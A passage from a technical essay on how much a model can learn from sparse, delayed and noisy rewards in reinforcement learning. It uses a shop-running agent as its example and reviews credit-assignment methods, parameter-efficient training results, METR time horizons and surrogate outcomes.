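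For reinforcement learning, Ord first considered reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition problem. With one pass-or-fail reward per problem, such a model gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. He then considered software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, of which OpenAI's o3 could complete about half. He guessed that each attempt used a million output tokens, so training on those tasks would provide less than 1 bit per million tokens, around a millionth of what pretraining provides for the same amount of computation.

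Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Developers can raise the limit by awarding partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a more detailed score. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text in pretraining is of little use.

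Ord also had to explain why reinforcement learning had worked so well. His best guess was that scarce information limits the breadth of what a model learns but not the depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord likewise expected language models to improve greatly on the tasks developers chose for training, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. He did not test this hypothesis, but it would matter for goal formation because a goal has to guide a model's actions across varied situations.

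Tokens are probably the wrong unit for the shop. An agent could produce a million tokens in a day, and the developers would still wait until day 90 for the profit figure. The number of finished episodes limits the developers far more than the cost of computing does. Ord cites software entrepreneur Steve Newman's similar worry that a model trained on month-long projects would learn only one bit from each.

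### How luck reduces the information

Even one bit per quarter greatly overestimates what a model can learn from the shop's rewards, because that limit counts everything unpredictable about a reward, including luck. Suppose the developers replace the profit figure with a pass or fail, depending on whether the shop beat expectations. About half the shops pass, so each result contains about one bit, but nearly all of that information is about customers, competitors and carriers.

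If the noise in profit follows a normal distribution, the information that profit provides about one decision is at most:

½ log₂(1 + signal/noise)

The signal is the variance in profit due to the decision, and the noise is the variance due to everything else. If a coin toss decides between two options whose expected profits differ by $50, the signal is 25², or 625, and the noise is 5,000², or 25 million. The ratio is 1 to 40,000, the same as for a single shop's policy-gradient update, and it gives 0.000018 bits.

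At that rate, the developers need at least 55,000 shops to collect the one bit needed to tell which option is better. The true number is higher because the information from different shops partly overlaps. With 55,000 shops, the developers would adopt the better option about 88% of the time, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a reliable test takes 314,000 shops.

A more precise reward would not help much. Knowing only whether the shop beat expectations provides about 0.000011 bits of information about the decision, nearly two thirds as much as knowing the exact profit. The extra digits from recording profit to the cent are almost entirely noise.

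The size of the effect matters far more. If the agent chose between two overall strategies whose expected profits differed by $5,000, each shop's profit could provide up to 0.16 bits about the choice, so profits from seven shops might provide a whole bit. Late, noisy rewards are much better suited to choosing among a few very different strategies than to refining many small decisions. How many bits it takes to choose between goals is a separate question, because two goals may lead to nearly the same profit.

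### Why a few bits may be enough

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, wrote in July 2026 that he at first accepted reasoning like Ord's but then could not reconcile it with the results. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and he reports strong gains in as few as ten. *LoRA Without Regret* gives a sense of the scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1, learned from 512 attempts per update, so at no more than one bit per attempt, ten such updates would contain at most 5,120 bits.

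Millidge argues against the possible explanation that the model's own attempts are unusually good training data. Developers can also collect a model's successful attempts and train it to imitate every token. This gives the model far more bits from the same text, but he says it improves the model less than a policy gradient does.

He attributes the difference to the objective. To imitate a successful attempt, the model has to learn everything about it, including its phrasing and detours, and most of this has no effect on success. With a policy gradient, all of the information in the reward is about success. Pretraining therefore provides many more bits, but most of them are irrelevant to the task.

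Millidge's second point is that a pretrained model may need only a small change. It already has the language, the facts and many of the methods it needs, so reinforcement learning only has to make the useful behaviour more common. He contrasts this with older systems that learned video games from scratch. Those systems also had to learn to see and act from the reward, so they needed enormous amounts of play.

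Millidge accepts the rest of the information argument. He writes that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch and that it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Developers increasingly produce such a model through "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want before they start to reward it. This could also raise the pass rate on long tasks if suitable examples exist.

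The reply seems persuasive for mathematics and programming, where a reliable checker decides whether an attempt succeeded, but it applies poorly to the shop. Millidge describes the single bit from an attempt as "all signal", adding in a footnote that it may have high variance and that he assumes a perfectly specified reward. Profit measures exactly what the shop's developers care about, but chance determines nearly all of the difference between one quarter and the next, so a quarter's profit provides almost no information about how to earn more.

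### Training only a few parameters

If reinforcement learning provides few bits, a very small change to a model should be able to hold everything the model learns from it. *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each large weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. At rank 1, each correction is a single column multiplied by a single row.

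The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. For each rank, they tried a range of learning rates and compared the best results with those from training the whole model. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the experiment. Larger runs with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave similar results on harder problems.

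One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which makes 320,000 rewards and at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 add-on has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work cited in the post found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the add-on could hold about 6 million bits, far more than the rewards provide. In supervised training, where the model imitates written answers token by token, low-rank add-ons fell behind once the dataset was large enough, which supports the explanation that reinforcement learning gives the model less information to store.

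Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the add-on far smaller in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, adjusts the most important directions in each of the model's weight matrices along fixed random patterns. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and many matrices can share the same few strengths. They used it with GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

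Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Supervised training of 13 parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

This supports Millidge's claim that a pretrained model may need only a small change. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to solve the problems and had to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Thirteen parameters can hold very little new knowledge of arithmetic.

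The size of the gain is less certain than the headline result implies. In a separate set of results from the same paper, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised that to 91.8%. The results on harder problems are better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training, so the 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the full gain.

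Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The supervised comparison trained models on written solutions rather than their own successful attempts, so it doesn't directly test Millidge's claim about imitation.

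Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined whether such small updates work beyond the training problems. An update that takes few bits to write down has little room to store memorised answers, so a model that performs well on its training problems after such an update should also perform well on new problems of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues used this idea to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy on new problems. They trained a larger add-on with reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version to match it token by token.

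The small versions kept 84–97% of the performance of the larger ones and were on average about 14,800 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original model. A model can therefore learn more than a list of memorised answers from few bits. The guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change over time, which would rule out most markets.

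In their results on mathematics, training the small add-on with feedback on every token also produced rewards 10% higher than training it directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. Even though a small add-on can hold the solution, a model may find it faster when training provides more information.

None of these experiments used a small number of rewards. Morris and colleagues made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass, for a total of 90,000 rewards. At the initial pass rate of 76%, each reward contains up to 0.8 bits, so the whole run provided up to about 70,000 bits to set 13 numbers. The checker compared each answer with the correct one immediately, and luck in the outside world didn't affect the rewards.

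The profits of 90,000 shops would provide much less information. The agent's 40 coin-toss decisions account for only a thousandth of the variance in profit, so each shop's profit provides at most 0.00072 bits about all 40 decisions combined. The 90,000 shops would therefore provide at most about 65 bits, fewer than the 208 bits in the 13-parameter update. But a useful change to the shop agent might take far fewer than 208 bits, especially if it shifted many decisions together.

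### Can training extend to longer tasks?

The pass-rate argument led some people to predict that developers would be unable to train models on much longer tasks. In early 2025, contributors to the forum LessWrong discussed a plan for developers to double the length of their training problems every six months. Supporters expected long problems to teach skills that short ones do not, such as judging which intermediate results are worth pursuing.

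A critic objected that this was circular, because a model needs that sense to solve very hard problems but was supposed to acquire it by solving them. A model that chose its intermediate steps badly might need a million attempts, each a million tokens long, to succeed once. The critic predicted that gradual lengthening would fail past some point, because reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has and does not create new ones. Another contributor replied that even a very small model solves a surprising share of competition problems when it can make 10,000 attempts at each, so a model's hidden abilities might be extensive.

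In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted more broadly that reinforcement learning would produce reliable tools for particular tasks, but only "fixed-horizon" agency. He expected that extending this agency to longer tasks would take steeply increasing amounts of computing, and that models would never learn a general way to stay on course for as long as a task required.

Lengthening tasks gradually has a mathematical advantage over a sudden jump. If a task consists of independent steps of equal difficulty, doubling its length squares the pass rate. A model that succeeds 70% of the time at one length would succeed 49% of the time at twice the length, and each attempt would still provide nearly one bit of information. At 100 times the length, it would succeed about three times in 10¹⁶ attempts. Developers can avoid such a low pass rate by training at each length until the pass rate recovers,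 then doubling the length again. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) studies this kind of training in theory and also defines difficulty by how often the model succeeds before training.

The plan works only if the pass rate recovers. If long tasks require an ability that short tasks never require, such as keeping track of many interacting parts of an unfamiliar project, the pass rate might stay low however carefully the developers lengthen the tasks. This was the critic's real claim, and it can't be tested by arithmetic.

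The best public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons on software tasks of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (released in December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

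METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had reported the same rate but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing. The rate apparently had not slowed by November.

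Task length grew about 60-fold, from 40 minutes to a working week, which is about six doublings in less than two years. Anyone who expected progress to stop at tasks of a few hours was wrong. Ruthenis's claim about computing is harder to judge because spending on training also grew very quickly, and cost and task length could both be rising exponentially.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training on longer tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph doesn't show how developers achieved the gains, and that much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. Ord points out that the leading companies don't usually publish how long their training episodes are. Models have learned to complete longer tasks even though successes are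 scarce, but the time horizons don't show which method made this possible.

Models perform worse on less tidy work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate that models complete real internal tasks with 80% reliability only when those tasks take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's 80% horizon for a leading model was already 4 hours in early 2026. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's experts may work up to ten times faster. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

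METR found a similar weakness on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The article notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Ruthenis's doubt that reinforcement learning would carry over to fields without easy checks has held up better than the prediction about task length.

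A task that takes a person a week can take a model much less time, and a program can often check the result as soon as the model finishes. Developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel, find the rare success and reinforce it. If the pass rate is one in a million, each attempt provides about 0.000021 bits of information on average. That is almost the same amount as a shop's profit provides about a single $50 decision. But the one successful attempt is easy to recognise and provides about 20 bits. The shop's developers cannot search for a success this way, because the most profitable of a million shops will mostly have been lucky.

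## Can better algorithms carry credit across a long gap?

GRPO gives every decision in an episode the same credit. Researchers have spent decades on algorithms that try to improve on equal credit, and most of this work builds on four ideas. An algorithm can pass predictions backwards one step at a time, track how a forecast of the final reward changes during the episode, link the reward directly to a remembered moment, or estimate how much more likely an action is once the outcome is known. All four address step delay, and most of the evidence for them comes from games and simulations.

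### Passing predictions back one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning trains a value function, like the critic in PPO. After each step it compares two successive predictions of future reward:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the predicted reward from situation sₜ onwards, rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ is the discount factor. If δₜ is positive, events turned out better than predicted, and the algorithm raises V(sₜ) by a fraction of δₜ set by the learning rate. The policy gradient can use δₜ in place of the final reward minus the baseline, so an action gets credit as soon as the prediction rises.

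The shop shows how slowly this can work. Suppose there is no luck or discounting, every quarter ends with the same profit, and all the predictions start at zero. In the first quarter, only the prediction at the 40th decision changes, because only that decision comes just before a reward. In the second quarter, the prediction at the 39th decision changes too. The prediction at the first decision doesn't change until the 40th quarter, and then only very slightly. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 400 quarters to get halfway to the right value.

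Learning is much slower if each prediction is a plain average of everything the algorithm has seen follow that situation. The zeros from the early quarters then count as much as later values, and getting halfway takes around 10¹⁷ quarters. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *RUDDER*, showing that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong prediction grows exponentially with the number of steps before the reward.

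Eligibility traces speed this up. The algorithm keeps a marker for every situation the agent has visited, and each marker fades by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When a surprise occurs, the algorithm updates all the earlier predictions at once, in proportion to their markers. For policy gradients, Zhang gives the equivalent formula, called generalized advantage estimation:

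Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Âₜ is the credit for the action at step t. If λ is 0, the action gets credit only for the next change in the prediction, and if λ is 1, it gets credit for everything that follows, including all the noise. With λ at 0.9 and no discounting, a surprise at the shop's 40th decision adds 1.6% of its size to the credit for the first decision.

Discounting is a serious problem over longer gaps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, of its value. A profit of $20,000 shrinks to 86 cents, and the $50 at stake in one decision shrinks to about a fifth of a cent. If λ is 0.95, the factor in the formula above falls to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

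Developers can raise the discount factor, γ. At 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and at 0.9999 it keeps 90%. But learning may be slower. Pignatelli and colleagues give the standard guarantee that each full round of updates multiplies the largest prediction error by at most γ. The error therefore halves within 69 rounds at 0.99 and within 693 at 0.999. A higher discount factor also adds more noise from unrelated events along the way.

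### Crediting changes in the forecast

*RUDDER* takes a different approach, called return decomposition. It trains a network on finished episodes to forecast the final reward at every step, using everything that has happened so far. The credit for step t is the change in the forecast:

cₜ = R̂(s₀, …, sₜ) − R̂(s₀, …, sₜ₋₁)

Suppose the shop's profit forecast starts at $20,000. The agent signs a good supplier contract on day 2, and the forecast rises to $20,050. On day 40 a rival shop closes, and the forecast rises to $23,000. The final profit is $22,600. The contract gets $50 of credit, the step on which the rival closed gets $2,950, and the final correction is −$400. These add up to $2,600, the difference between the actual profit and the first forecast.

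With a perfect forecast, an action's credit arrives immediately, and the algorithm only has to average it over many episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also proved that redistributing reward within an episode doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the total stays the same. So a bad forecast can slow learning, but it can't make a worse policy optimal.

By day 89, the shop's accounts contain nearly all of the quarter's profit, so the forecasting network could learn to predict the profit from the accounts alone. The contract would then get no credit. *RUDDER* avoids this by giving the network only the differences between successive situations, so that no single input contains the running total.

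Early results were impressive on tasks built to have delayed rewards. In one artificial task, Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured how many episodes an agent needed to reach 90% of the best possible reward. When they lengthened the delay from 10 steps to 35, the number rose from 3,520 to 3,850 with *RUDDER*, from 10,921 to 50,464 with a method that averaged the final rewards, and from 66,141 to 383,422 with Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning.

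The advantage was smaller on 52 Atari video games, most of which have no long delay. PPO learned faster with *RUDDER* on 32 games and slower on 20, and its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their network has difficulty with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

### Linking the outcome to a remembered moment

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, gave an agent a memory of earlier moments in the episode and used its recollections to assign credit. If the agent recalls moment k while it is in situation sₜ, the algorithm adds some of the value it predicts at time t to the reward at moment k:

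new reward at k = rₖ + (a constant) × V(sₜ)

If the shop agent looks back at the supplier contract on day 80, when its prospects are excellent, credit goes directly to the decision on day 2 and skips the days in between.

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) identifies two weaknesses in the method. The earlier moment and the reward must fall within the same stretch of experience that the algorithm processes at once, so very long delays are impractical. The method also can't divide a reward, such as a quarter's profit, among several moments that each explain part of it.

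Their alternative learns to explain each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier situations:

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

The term b(sₜ) is the part of the reward that the present situation explains, and g(sₜ) is a gate between 0 and 1 that opens when earlier events matter. Each c(sₖ) is one earlier situation's contribution, which Raposo and colleagues call a synthetic return. Once the network has learned these contributions, the agent gets c(sₜ) as an extra reward as soon as it enters situation sₜ, however late the real reward will be.

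One of their experiments closely resembles the shop example with luck removed. An agent moved a paddle to catch 20 falling balls, one after another, and was told only the total at the end. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps of training. Without them, it averaged 13 after 200 million steps. In another task, they set the discount factor to zero across the gap so that no prediction could pass back through it, and the agent still learned which earlier situation led to the reward.

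Raposo and colleagues' best-known result, also from 2021, was on the Atari game *Skiing*, in which the penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end. Their agent reached human performance in less than 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous best system. These figures are for the best training runs, and they report that results varied substantially between runs. Someone running a shop and making 40 decisions per quarter would need 37.5 million quarters to make 1.5 billion decisions.

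The method also has trouble telling causes from things that accompany them. When several situations predict the same reward equally well, the formula doesn't determine which one gets the credit. If the new supplier always sends a welcome email after the agent signs, the email could get the credit that should go to the contract.

Today's language models already have something like this memory, because their transformer architecture lets them refer back to anything in their context. That doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Ni and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, tested memory and credit assignment separately and found that transformers improved only memory. An agent might remember on day 90 exactly which contract it signed on day 2 and still not know whether the contract raised profit.

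### Looking back from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how likely it makes each earlier action look. The credit depends on a ratio:

ρ = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

The ratio ρ is the probability that the agent took action a in situation s, given how things turned out, divided by the probability that it takes that action in s when the outcome is not yet known. With a single reward at the end, the estimated value of the action is the average of ρ times the reward.

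Suppose the agent chooses the cheaper of two suppliers in 50% of all quarters, but in 60% of the quarters that beat expectations. The ratio ρ is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so choosing the cheaper supplier gets extra credit. If blue packaging is as common in the quarters that beat expectations as in all quarters, its ratio is 1 and it gets no extra credit. By Bayes' rule, ρ is also the chance of beating expectations after the action divided by the chance before it.

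The hard part is estimating h. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* trains a second network to predict which action the agent took, given the situation and what happened later. As *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, this turns credit assignment into supervised learning and gives no credit to actions that don't affect the reward. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the true h is usually unknown, so the accuracy of the credit depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

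The 2019 experiments used small diagnostic tasks, with results averaged over 100 runs. In one task, the agent walked along a chain of situations, each with a shortcut straight to the goal. Hindsight credit helped most when the agent usually took the long way, because the method can also update actions the agent did not take. An ordinary policy gradient learns about the shortcut mainly from the few times the agent uses it.

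The supplier example made the problem look much easier than it is for the shop. A decision worth $50 raises the chance of beating expectations so little that the better option appears in 50.2% of good quarters instead of 50%. The developers would need results from about 490,000 shops to detect that difference reliably, compared with 314,000 if they used the full profit figures.

### Versions for language-model agents

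Researchers have revived these ideas for language models. Zhang counts 47 papers on credit assignment for language models between 2024 and early 2026, including three on hindsight or counterfactual credit that appeared in a single week of March 2026.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model to estimate h. The method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and scores each action the model took by the probability the model then assigns to it. HCAPO divides each score by the episode's average, limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and adds the resulting credit to the credit from GRPO.

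HCAPO only loosely approximates the original formula. The original compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, whereas HCAPO compares the action's probability with those of other actions in the same episode. A routine action that is likely whether or not the outcome is known could therefore get extra credit.

HCAPO still worked well in two simulations. ALFWorld is a text-based household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore, and WebShop is an imitation shopping site with a 15-step limit. Qwen2.5-7B trained with HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% with GRPO, and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%.

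#### Hindsight credit from a map of attempts

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, estimate the hindsight ratio without asking the model anything. They assume that each action always leads to the same next situation, and that the chance of success depends only on the present situation. The ratio is then the chance of success in the new situation divided by the chance in the old one, and its logarithm gives the credit for a step:

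credit = log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the forecast chance of eventual success from situation s, and s′ is the next situation. *RUDDER* is very similar, but it uses the change in the forecast itself instead of the change in its logarithm.

To estimate Φ, the algorithm merges eight attempts at the same task into a map, in which attempts that reach the same situation share a point. Success has a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. For every other point, the algorithm averages the values of the points that follow it, weighted by how often the agent went to each. It then multiplies that average by 0.95, so that shorter routes score higher. The algorithm repeats this calculation until the values stop changing.

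Suppose all eight attempts pass through the kitchen. Four then open the fridge, and three of those succeed. The other four open a cabinet, and one succeeds. Ignoring the factor of 0.95, Φ is 0.5 in the kitchen, 0.75 at the fridge and 0.25 at the cabinet. The algorithm rescales the credit among actions taken from the same place, which gives +1 for the fridge and −1 for the cabinet. It then adds GRPO's credit for the whole attempt, +1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

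| First action | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | +2 | 0 |
| Open the cabinet | 0 | −2 |

GRPO alone would have assigned −1 to opening the fridge in a failed attempt. The map keeps a good decision from being penalized for a later mistake.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for 150 updates. On ALFWorld, their method reached a success rate of 95.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.1% for GRPO, and 96.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.4% for GRPO. GraphGPO, a rival method that scores each step by its distance from success on a similar map, reached 91.0% and 94.1%. On WebShop, the larger model improved from 75.4% to 82.4%, about the same as GraphGPO's 82.0%.

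With the larger model, *GraphHCA*'s lead over HCAPO on ALFWorld depends on which version of HCAPO is used. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with the basic version, which scored 91.4%. Tan and colleagues had also tested a version that shares credit between neighbouring steps, and it scored 96.9%, the same as *GraphHCA*. With the smaller model, *GraphHCA* was still well ahead, at 95.7% to 87.2%.

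*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and gives the step credit more weight when the model had assigned its response a low probability. With the smaller model, this method reached a 96.9% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt cut the success rate to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got which weights. The 96.9% comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, and the same run was at 92.2% after 150 updates.

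#### Letting the agent cite its own best steps

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) addresses longer tasks, in which an agent answers difficult research questions by searching a collection of documents. When the agent's context fills up, it writes a summary to replace the earlier text and cites the turns that provided the most important evidence. The algorithm treats these citations as the model's own estimate of which turns deserve credit.

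It then checks that opinion against other attempts at the same question. Two searches match if they return largely the same documents. A cited turn in a successful attempt normally gets extra credit. It gets even more if at least two successful attempts cite a matching turn and no failed attempt does, but the extra credit disappears if any failed attempt cites it too. In a failed attempt, a cited turn can get extra blame if at least two failures cite a match and no success does. The algorithm multiplies GRPO's credit for the attempt by the resulting weight:

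credit for turn t = wₜ × (credit for the whole attempt)

On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, agents trained this way averaged about 39 turns per question with Qwen3-32B and 38 with Qwen3-8B. The table compares their accuracy with that of other methods and of incomplete versions of *Self-Credit*.

| Training method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| Summaries, with equal credit for every turn (SUPO) | 36.9% | 32.1% |
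| Strongest rival (ECHO, which keeps selected turns instead of a summary) | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| *Self-Credit* | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| *Self-Credit* without the check against other attempts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| *Self-Credit* with random citations | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| *Self-Credit* without extra blame for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |

The comparison with SUPO is the most informative because both methods use summaries, while GRPO does not. It suggests that better credit assignment added 8 to 10 points. But the test had only 83 questions, so the 5.6-point lead over ECHO on the larger model is a difference of fewer than five questions, averaged over three runs.

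### Where the extra information comes from

All of these methods calculate credit from information the developers already have: the final rewards, the record of each episode, and whatever the model knew beforehand. They can use it much better than GRPO does, but they don't produce new outcomes.

The benefit of a better algorithm therefore depends on what makes the reward uncertain. In ALFWorld, an attempt fails mainly because the agent made a mistake, and the developers can repeat the same chore as often as they like, so identifying the mistaken step solves most of the problem. In the shop, most of the uncertainty comes from outside luck. Testing one of the 40 decisions takes more than 314,000 episodes, and an algorithm that perfectly separated the effects of all 40 would save only about 300 of them.

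A forecast can do more if it accounts for luck, though it can only remove the effects of luck that leaves some trace in the record. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer deciding whether a particular brand is worth repairing. Bad weather delays some deliveries and raises their cost, and a network that has learned the effect of weather can remove it from the comparison between brands. The shop's forecast could use industry-wide sales in the same way, which would save as many episodes as a baseline that uses them. Because the market has a large effect, a network could learn that effect from far fewer quarters than it would need for the effect of one discount.

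The model's prior knowledge could help even more. If a language model trained on a lot of text about retail could already pick the better option in a $50 decision 88% of the time, its choice would be as informative as results from 55,000 shops. Using prior knowledge seems to be the most promising way for credit assignment to help with noisy, late rewards, though that knowledge does not come from the late rewards themselves.

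The map in *GraphHCA* would not help the shop. Two real shops never reach exactly the same situation, so no two attempts would share a point on the map. When only one attempt passes through a point, Zhu and colleagues set the step credit to zero, which leaves only ordinary GRPO.

None of the agent experiments involved a long wait, either. In *GraphHCA*, collecting a batch of attempts took 184 seconds, and at the reported speed all 150 updates would take about nine hours. The 300 updates in the granularity-adaptive experiment, at about 372 seconds each, would take 31 hours, which is less than two days of a real shop's quarter. Better credit assignment could reduce the number of quarters that developers need, but they would still have to wait 90 days for the first profit figure, unless they trained on an early forecast instead.

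### When the model is wrong about causes

Mistakes about what caused a reward do the least harm in *RUDDER*, because the credits in each episode still add up to the real reward. If the forecast credits the welcome email for a signed contract, the agent learns more slowly, but signing good contracts remains the best policy.

HCAPO and *Self-Credit* don't have this protection, because they change the total credit assigned in an episode. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the agent always cites a search that makes no difference. Under GRPO, the search gets +1 in each success and −1 in each failure, and these cancel out. If a citation doubles the credit in successful attempts only, the search gets +2 and −1, an average gain of 0.5 per attempt. The agent would search this way more and more often, and collecting more attempts would not correct the error.

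The check against other attempts is meant to prevent this by removing the extra credit from any turn that failed attempts also cite. When Yin and colleagues removed the check, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 40.6% to 28.9%, lower than with random citations that did go through the check. When they removed only the extra blame for repeated failures, the same model searched excessively and failed to settle on an answer.

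The check would work badly in the shop, where success is mostly luck. If two shops cite the same useless decision, both have a 25% chance of beating expectations together and a 25% chance of falling short together, so the decision would get undeserved extra credit or blame about half the time.

A model can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Tan and colleagues found that HCAPO's critic readily recognised the final step of a chore, such as cleaning an object, but sometimes gave low scores to the earlier steps that made it possible, such as walking to the right place or opening a container. Sharing credit between neighbouring steps largely fixed this in ALFWorld, where cause and result are usually close together, but it would do little for a contract signed 88 days before the profit arrives.

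Correcting such a mistake from outcomes alone would be slow. If the model were 88% confident in the wrong option for a $50 decision, the developers would need profit figures from about 40,000 shops just to bring that confidence down to 50%, even if they weighed the evidence perfectly. Until then, training would mostly reinforce what the model already believed about running a shop, with little influence from the late reward.

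Developers might not notice the mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that the signals used to train agents step by step and the tests used to evaluate them may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If both treated frequent advertising as good for a shop, an agent that wasted money on advertisements would appear to be improving until someone checked the profits.

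## What does a model learn when an early measure stands in for the late outcome?

Developers who cannot wait 90 days for a profit figure can reward something they can measure sooner. They might use the shop's first-week sales, ask a person or another model to forecast its profit, or train a critic to estimate that profit from the state of the business on day 7. Each is a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome it predicts.

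Online platforms routinely rely on surrogates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts agreed that platforms care most about results over quarters or years, but a typical experiment lasts 3 days to 3 months.

A surrogate can also reduce noise, because a forecast made on day 7 isn't affected by luck in the remaining 83 days. Suppose the forecast varies by only $1,000 for reasons unrelated to a decision, and still reflects the decision's full $50 effect. The developers could test the decision with about 12,600 shops instead of 314,000, and have the answer in a week. But a forecast may miss part of the effect or get its direction wrong.

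### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, worked out when an early forecast gives the right answer. Their method needs two sets of data. The first is historical and contains early measures S, background characteristics X and the late outcome Y. Researchers use it to fit a regression that predicts the late outcome:

Ŷ = β₀ + β_S S + β_X X

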